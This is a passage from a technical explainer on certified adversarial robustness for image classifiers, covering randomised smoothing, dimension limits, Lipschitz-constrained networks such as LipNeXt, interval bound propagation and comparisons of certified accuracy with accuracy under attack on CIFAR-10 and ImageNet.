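These results do not match a simple reading of the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke speculated that good robust networks for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, based on 14 million training images and an effective dimension in the thousands. With the intrinsic dimension of about 40 estimated by Pope and colleagues, the same formula gives 560 million parameters. The size of ViT-g/14 lies between the two predictions, so we cannot tell from its 71% robust accuracy which dimension is right.

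The leading CIFAR-10 network has roughly one parameter for each distinct synthetic image. The law would require about 30 per image if we use an intrinsic dimension of 30, and about 3,000 if we use the ambient dimension. But the law applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training labels, and a network trained on hundreds of millions of different images, each seen only once or twice, has little chance to memorise them. Adding data can then improve robustness without the network having to grow in proportion to nd.

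## What do certified defences show about dimension?

The 73.7% robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network is an upper bound, whereas certified defences provide lower bounds. These lower bounds are much lower than 73.7% so far, partly because of dimension, though dimension sometimes limits what can be proved more than it limits the network's actual robustness.

Checking robustness exactly is rarely practical. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that deciding whether any perturbation within the budget changes a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size. Certified defences instead rely on proving a simpler statement that implies robustness. If the proof fails for an image, the network may still be robust there.

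### A vote under random noise

Randomised smoothing builds a certifiable classifier out of any ordinary network. The method makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and runs the network on each copy. The most frequent class is the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if this class wins a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no l2 perturbation smaller than

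σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. As before, Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and the top class wins 97.7% of the votes, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the certified radius is 1.

The proof shows that the most fragile network with the same vote is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 along that direction, so if 97.7% of the noisy copies stay on the correct side, the boundary is two standard deviations away, at a distance of 1. Moving the image halfway to the boundary lowers the vote to 84%, and moving it all the way lowers it to 50%. Every other network with the same vote does at least as well. The vote alone cannot support a radius larger than 1, because the network might be this linear classifier.

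Nobody can compute the vote exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, accepting a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, because the sample might have missed rare copies that would be classified differently. A larger radius therefore usually requires more noise, which obscures the image. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 67% to 44%.

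### From a ball to a box

The certificate limits the l2 length of the perturbation, so it covers a ball. An l-infinity budget of ε covers a box whose corners lie ε√d from its centre. A certified l2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 1/√d, which is 4.6/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.66/255 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

To cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the ball needs a radius of 1.74. If the top class wins 90% of the votes, σ must be about 1.36, which is more than the full range of a pixel value. For ImageNet at 4/255, the radius is 6.1 and σ is about 4.7.

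Three papers from 2020 examined whether another kind of noise could avoid this. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise distribution that protects every possible base network. Shifting such noise by an allowed perturbation must leave its distribution nearly unchanged, since otherwise some base network's outputs could differ enough to change the vote. The box contains perturbations of l2 length at least ε√(d/2) in at least d/2 perpendicular directions. The noise must be spread out along all of these directions, so its variance in most pixel values must grow in proportion to d.

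That theorem describes the growth well, but its bound is loose at actual image sizes. To certify an l-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with a 90% vote, it requires an average noise level of only 0.034, while Gaussian smoothing needs 1.36. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved a much tighter limit for noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixel values. With a 90% vote, no such noise can certify an l-infinity radius more than about 1.7 times what Gaussian noise gives. Uniform noise between −b and b can certify a radius of at most 2b/d, which is far worse in high dimensions.

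The proof uses a network that classifies an image by the sum of its pixel values. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the sum by εd, while independent noise changes it by only about σ√d. The attack therefore changes the sum as much as the noise does once ε reaches about σ/√d. Small changes add up in the same way in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, covered the widest range of methods. They showed that, for large d, a smoothing scheme that relies only on how often the network predicts each class cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an l-infinity radius of order 1/√d, even if the noise distribution changes from image to image.

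### What the limits leave open

These theorems limit how much robustness can be proved from the vote alone. The smoothed classifier may withstand much larger l-infinity changes, and a certificate that used more information about the network might show this.

The 1/√d limit also assumes a fixed noise level, but larger images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues compare a 56 by 56 image with a 224 by 224 version of the same picture. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of the larger image divides the standard deviation of independent noise by four, so a classifier that works at σ = 0.25 on the small image can work at σ = 1 on the large one. The certified l2 radius becomes four times as large, and so does √d, which leaves the l-infinity radius unchanged. The noise does eventually drown out every single pixel, as Blum and colleagues say, but the picture can still be recognisable. As with the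 enlarged digits of Shafahi and colleagues, adding pixels without adding content does not reduce robustness.

Low intrinsic dimension can help in a similar way. If CIFAR-10 images lay on a flat 30-dimensional surface, only about 1% of the squared length of the noise would lie along the surface, and a filter could remove the rest without damaging the image. Diffusion models are suited to this because their corrections point back towards the data. The ImageNet system in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model to clean each noisy photograph before passing it to a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images.

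In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), plain smoothing certified 23.8% of MNIST digits at σ = 0.5 and an l2 radius of 1.5, while smoothing with a denoiser certified 53.0%. Adding the denoiser lowered accuracy at radius zero from 97.4% to 93.4%. A poor denoiser makes the votes less decisive but does not invalidate the certificate, because the theorem treats the denoiser and classifier together as one base network.

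### Why random noise rarely finds an attack

Random noise in d dimensions rarely crosses a nearby decision boundary when d is large, because only about 1/√d of its length points toward the boundary. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that if the boundary is flat and a distance ε away, the chance that noise whose length is a fixed multiple of ε crosses it shrinks exponentially with d.

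In experiments on networks that each distinguished two classes of CIFAR-10, a gradient-based attack fooled the typical network on about 90% of test images. Each of these images was then given 2,000 random perturbations, with l2 lengths up to a chosen multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack. When the limit was twice that length, at least one of the 2,000 fooled the network on only 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. On full-size ImageNet photographs, random perturbations of up to ten times the length fooled a ResNet-50 on 2.5% of the images and another network on 1.4%.

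The flat-boundary model explains the direction of this result but underestimates the effect of noise. Noise ten times as long as the attack typically moves a CIFAR-10 image less than a fifth of the way to a flat boundary, so 2,000 attempts should fool the network on fewer than one image in 10,000. They actually fooled it on 41% of images, which suggests that real boundaries curve around the images or that the attack often missed a shorter perturbation.

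Sutton and colleagues' conclusion that noise-based certification may need exponentially many samples holds for methods that search for adversarial examples by adding small noise. Cohen and colleagues instead use large noise and estimate a vote, and the number of samples this takes does not depend on d. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, compared with a certified radius of 1, because its spread in every direction has to be comparable to the radius. The certificate applies only to the vote, so the original network can still be fragile when it runs on a single clean image.

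Sutton and colleagues found that training on images with large random noise greatly reduced accuracy and hardly reduced vulnerability to attacks. But training with noise helps smoothing, because the network learns to classify the noisy copies of an image, and smoothing takes a majority vote over its predictions on those copies.

### Limiting how far a network can stretch

A network with a known Lipschitz constant L needs no vote. Its scores move by at most L times the l2 length of the perturbation. In the worst case, that movement lowers the top score and raises the runner-up equally, so the gap between them shrinks by at most √2 × L for each unit of length. The prediction therefore cannot change within a radius of

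(top score − second score) ÷ (√2 × L).

A large gap between the top two scores guarantees robustness only if the Lipschitz constant L is small. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2, yet an l2 change of about 0.07 eliminates it. On the same image, a network with L = 1 has a gap of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. Smoothing works by the same principle, because Φ⁻¹ of the vote for a class has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the base network is.

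The usual upper bound on L is the product of the layers' constants. If each of 20 layers can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.5, the bound is over 3,300 and the certificate is nearly useless, even though L itself may be much smaller if the directions each layer stretches most do not line up. Designers therefore keep each layer's constant at 1.

For a linear layer, this means that no singular value may exceed 1, but small ones are also harmful. If each of 32 layers kept only 90% of the distance between two classes, 3% would remain at the end, and no later layer could restore what was lost. The best designs therefore use orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values are all exactly 1. A penalty, as in Parseval networks, makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. Other designs use a formula that turns any matrix of trainable numbers into an orthogonal one. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson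 (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead take each training step along the set of orthogonal matrices, so the weights stay orthogonal apart from small rounding errors.

This is the opposite of making a network low-rank. A square orthogonal matrix has full rank and a condition number of 1. It only rotates or reflects the features, so their participation ratio stays the same. Each block in LipNeXt consists of rotations, shifts of some features to neighbouring positions, and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the features. These steps exactly preserve the distances between nearby inputs, except at points where a value changes sign. The blocks bring distant inputs together by folding the space, without flattening any directions. A final pooling step reduces the dimension.

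### What the constraint rules out

A classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still be highly accurate. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues constructed a smooth classifier for separated classes, and rescaling its scores gives it a constant of 1 without changing its answers or certified radii. The difficulty is representing such a classifier with layers that must each have a constant of at most 1.

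Ordinary ReLU layers are poorly suited to this because a ReLU sets every negative input to zero. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that a chain of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent the absolute value function without losing slope. Networks that sort small groups of features instead of using ReLU can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant, and so can ReLU networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input. These proofs cover functions with a single output and do not establish how large the network must be.

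Preserving distances also severely restricts image filters. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter acting on one channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to +1 or −1. Such a filter can shift or invert an image but cannot blur it or detect edges. LipNeXt compensates by using orthogonal matrices to combine shifted features. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%.

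The attention layers of transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant. They multiply features by weights that depend on those features, so the output can change arbitrarily fast when the inputs are large. The most robust ImageNet model under attack is a transformer, so this rules out directly certifying the most successful design.

Making LipNeXt wider helped more than making it deeper. Hu and colleagues tested it on 400 ImageNet classes at an l2 radius of 1, where a network with 32 layers and 2,048 features per position had 26.2% certified accuracy. Doubling the width raised this to 30.0%, while quadrupling the depth, which adds about as many parameters, raised it to only 26.8%. The advantage of width has a limit, since at a billion parameters a network with 32 layers did better than a wider one with 8. Still, these networks benefited from more feature dimensions, which fits the argument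 from interference better than the idea that robust features must be low-dimensional.

Certificates also depend on the software that computes them. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded. More generally, a common method for estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large.

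### Following a box through the network

Interval bound propagation works directly with l-infinity budgets. It starts with the box of all inputs that the attacker can reach and calculates a new box for every layer, large enough to contain all possible outputs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer with weights W and biases b. If the incoming box has centre μ and half-widths r, the outgoing one has

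centre Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU simply acts on the lower and upper ends of each interval. At the last layer, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes, the method computes lower bounds on the differences between the correct class's score and the others. If all of them are positive, the prediction is certified.

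The boxes are too large because each neuron gets its own interval, as if the neurons could vary independently. Suppose two inputs can each change by up to ε. One layer computes their sum and difference, both divided by √2, and the next layer does the same to those results. This recovers the original inputs, so each output can still change by at most ε. The method gives a bound of 1.41ε after the first layer, then 2ε after the second because it allows the sum and the difference to reach their extremes together.

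Width makes this much worse. With 512 neurons instead of two, and orthogonal weights of equal magnitude, each layer multiplies the half-width by √512, or about 22.6. If two such layers cancel each other out, the calculated range is 512 times too large, and every further pair multiplies the error by 512 again. The orthogonal layers that give the best l2 certificates can therefore be among the worst for interval bounds. If all the weights are non-negative, successive linear layers add no error, because |W| equals W.

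ReLUs add to the problem when an interval includes zero, since the neuron may be on or off. A tighter method would enclose the possible pairs of input and output in a triangle instead of a rectangle, but would need more computation.

To get useful certificates, training has to produce a network whose boxes stay small. The training program replaces the ordinary scores with the worst ones that the boxes allow and adjusts the weights to lower the resulting loss. A bound that is more accurate for a fixed network is evidently not always better for training one, perhaps because it produces a loss that is harder to minimise. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all recent leading methods for certified training still have interval bounds at their core, even though tighter bounds exist. Cohen and colleagues also quote a description of networks trained with a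 convex bound, in which many filters ended up "identically zero".

Those zeroed filters also show how a proof method can lower a network's dimension. Removing a filter makes the bounds easier to control, whether or not the filter made the network vulnerable to real attacks.

### Certificates from the shape of the data

The methods so far, apart from denoising, ignore where the data lie. Pal and colleagues, who proved that robustness requires at least one localised class, also constructed a certified classifier for data with a known low-dimensional structure. They assume that the classes are equally common and that each lies within a small distance of its own low-dimensional linear subspace. They also assume that the clean training points lie exactly on these subspaces, and that there are enough of them to express any point on the subspaces as a combination of training points.

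Their certified regions are polyhedra, whose flat faces and edges come from selected training points. A polyhedron can cover much more than a ball. Suppose inputs have three coordinates, with one class along the first axis and the other along the second. A classifier compares the absolute values of the first two coordinates. At the point (1, 0, 0), the largest safe ball has radius 0.71. The full safe region is unbounded, because the third coordinate can take any value and the first can increase without limit.

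On MNIST, Pal and colleagues found perturbations that their method provably withstands but randomised smoothing cannot certify. The two methods have different strengths, so the researchers combined them. The result does not show that the polyhedra are better against every attack, and handwritten digits are a favourable case for such simple structure.

The linear assumption is stricter than low intrinsic dimension. Even the one-dimensional curve of Stanczuk and colleagues does not fit in any linear subspace smaller than the full 100-dimensional space. Photographs of one object under changing light may fit the model well, but photographs of cats in every position and setting are much less likely to.

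Projected randomised smoothing, a method by Pfrommer and colleagues, needs only one subspace for all classes. It projects the image onto the main directions of variation, then applies the noise and the vote in the smaller space. If the certified radius there is R, the classifier's prediction stays the same under every input change whose projection is shorter than R, however large the change is in the discarded directions. This guarantee holds even if the data do not lie exactly in the subspace, but the classifier loses accuracy if the projection discards useful detail.

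Projection alone doesn't remove the 1/√d penalty for l-infinity attacks. A subspace that captures nearly all of the signal in photographs almost contains the brightness direction, so raising every pixel value by ε moves the projected image by about ε√d, as it does the original. The certified region is vastly larger than a ball, but it extends no further in this direction.

### Current certified accuracy

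The table compares certified results with robust accuracy under attack. The third column converts each l2 radius into the l-infinity budget it fully covers. STAPS and SABR are training methods based on interval bounds, and their figures come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

| Method | Budget | l-infinity budget covered | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
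|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | l2, 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 92.7% | 81.7%, certified |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | l2, 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 92.7% | 55.8%, certified |
| STAPS | l-infinity, 2/255 | 2/255 | 79.8% | 62.7%, certified |
| SABR | l-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3%, certified |
| Adversarial training, 2024 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7%, under attack |
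| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | l2, 36/255 | 0.09/255 | 57.0% | 41.2%, certified |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | l2, 1 | 0.66/255 | 41.0% | 22.4%, certified |
| Smoothing, 2019 | l2, 1 | 0.66/255 | 57% | 37%, certified with high probability |
| Adversarial training, 2024 | l-infinity, 4/255 | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0%, under attack |

The LipNeXt results are records for Lipschitz networks. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with extra synthetic images. On ImageNet at an l2 radius of 1, even the first smoothed networks from 2019 did better than the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt of 2026, and later denoising methods have done better still. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing needs thousands of passes through the network for each image and can occasionally issue a false certificate. A Lipschitz network needs one pass, and its guarantee is deterministic.

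At the largest l-infinity budgets, certified accuracy is far below empirical robust accuracy, with a gap of 38 percentage points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a certificate with an l2 radius of 1 covers less than a sixth of the budget at which the best adversarially trained network keeps 71.0% accuracy.

### Weak networks or weak proofs?

Attacking a certified network can separate the two. The attack's success rate sets an upper limit on the network's robustness, and any gap between that limit and the certified figure comes from a loose proof or a weak attack. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* gives both figures for several CIFAR-10 networks, including its own Lipschitz network, BRONet.

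| Network | l-infinity budget | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interval bounds | 8/255 | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| STAPS | 2/255 | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| BRONet | 2/255 | 68.8% | under 42.5% |

BRONet's certificate is for the l2 norm. Covering the whole l-infinity box of radius 2/255 requires an l2 radius of 111/255, and BRONet's certified accuracy is only 42.5% even at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255.

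For the network trained with plain interval bounds, a better proof could add at most a tenth of a point to certified accuracy. The network itself is weak, with a clean accuracy of only 48.9%. The proof method is still indirectly responsible, because training had to produce a network whose boxes stay small. An ordinary adversarially trained network can be far more robust and yet have boxes so large that the method certifies almost nothing. The gap of 38 points at 8/255 therefore mostly reflects the accuracy that a network loses to make this kind of proof work, not the limit on how robust a network can be.

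BRONet shows the opposite pattern. It did better than STAPS under attack at 2/255 but has a much lower certified accuracy there, so the proof may lose up to about 26 points. Converting from a ball to a box probably accounts for much of this loss. The conversion can't explain everything, because attacks at 8/255 reduced BRONet's accuracy to 21.0%, and no proof could certify more than that.

Lack of data and capacity also limits these networks. Adding synthetic images to the training set raised a LipNeXt's certified accuracy from 43.3% to 54.9% at an l2 radius of 108/255, with the same model size and proof method. Brau and colleagues cite measurements by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* attributes the small gaps between class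 scores in Lipschitz networks to their limited capacity.
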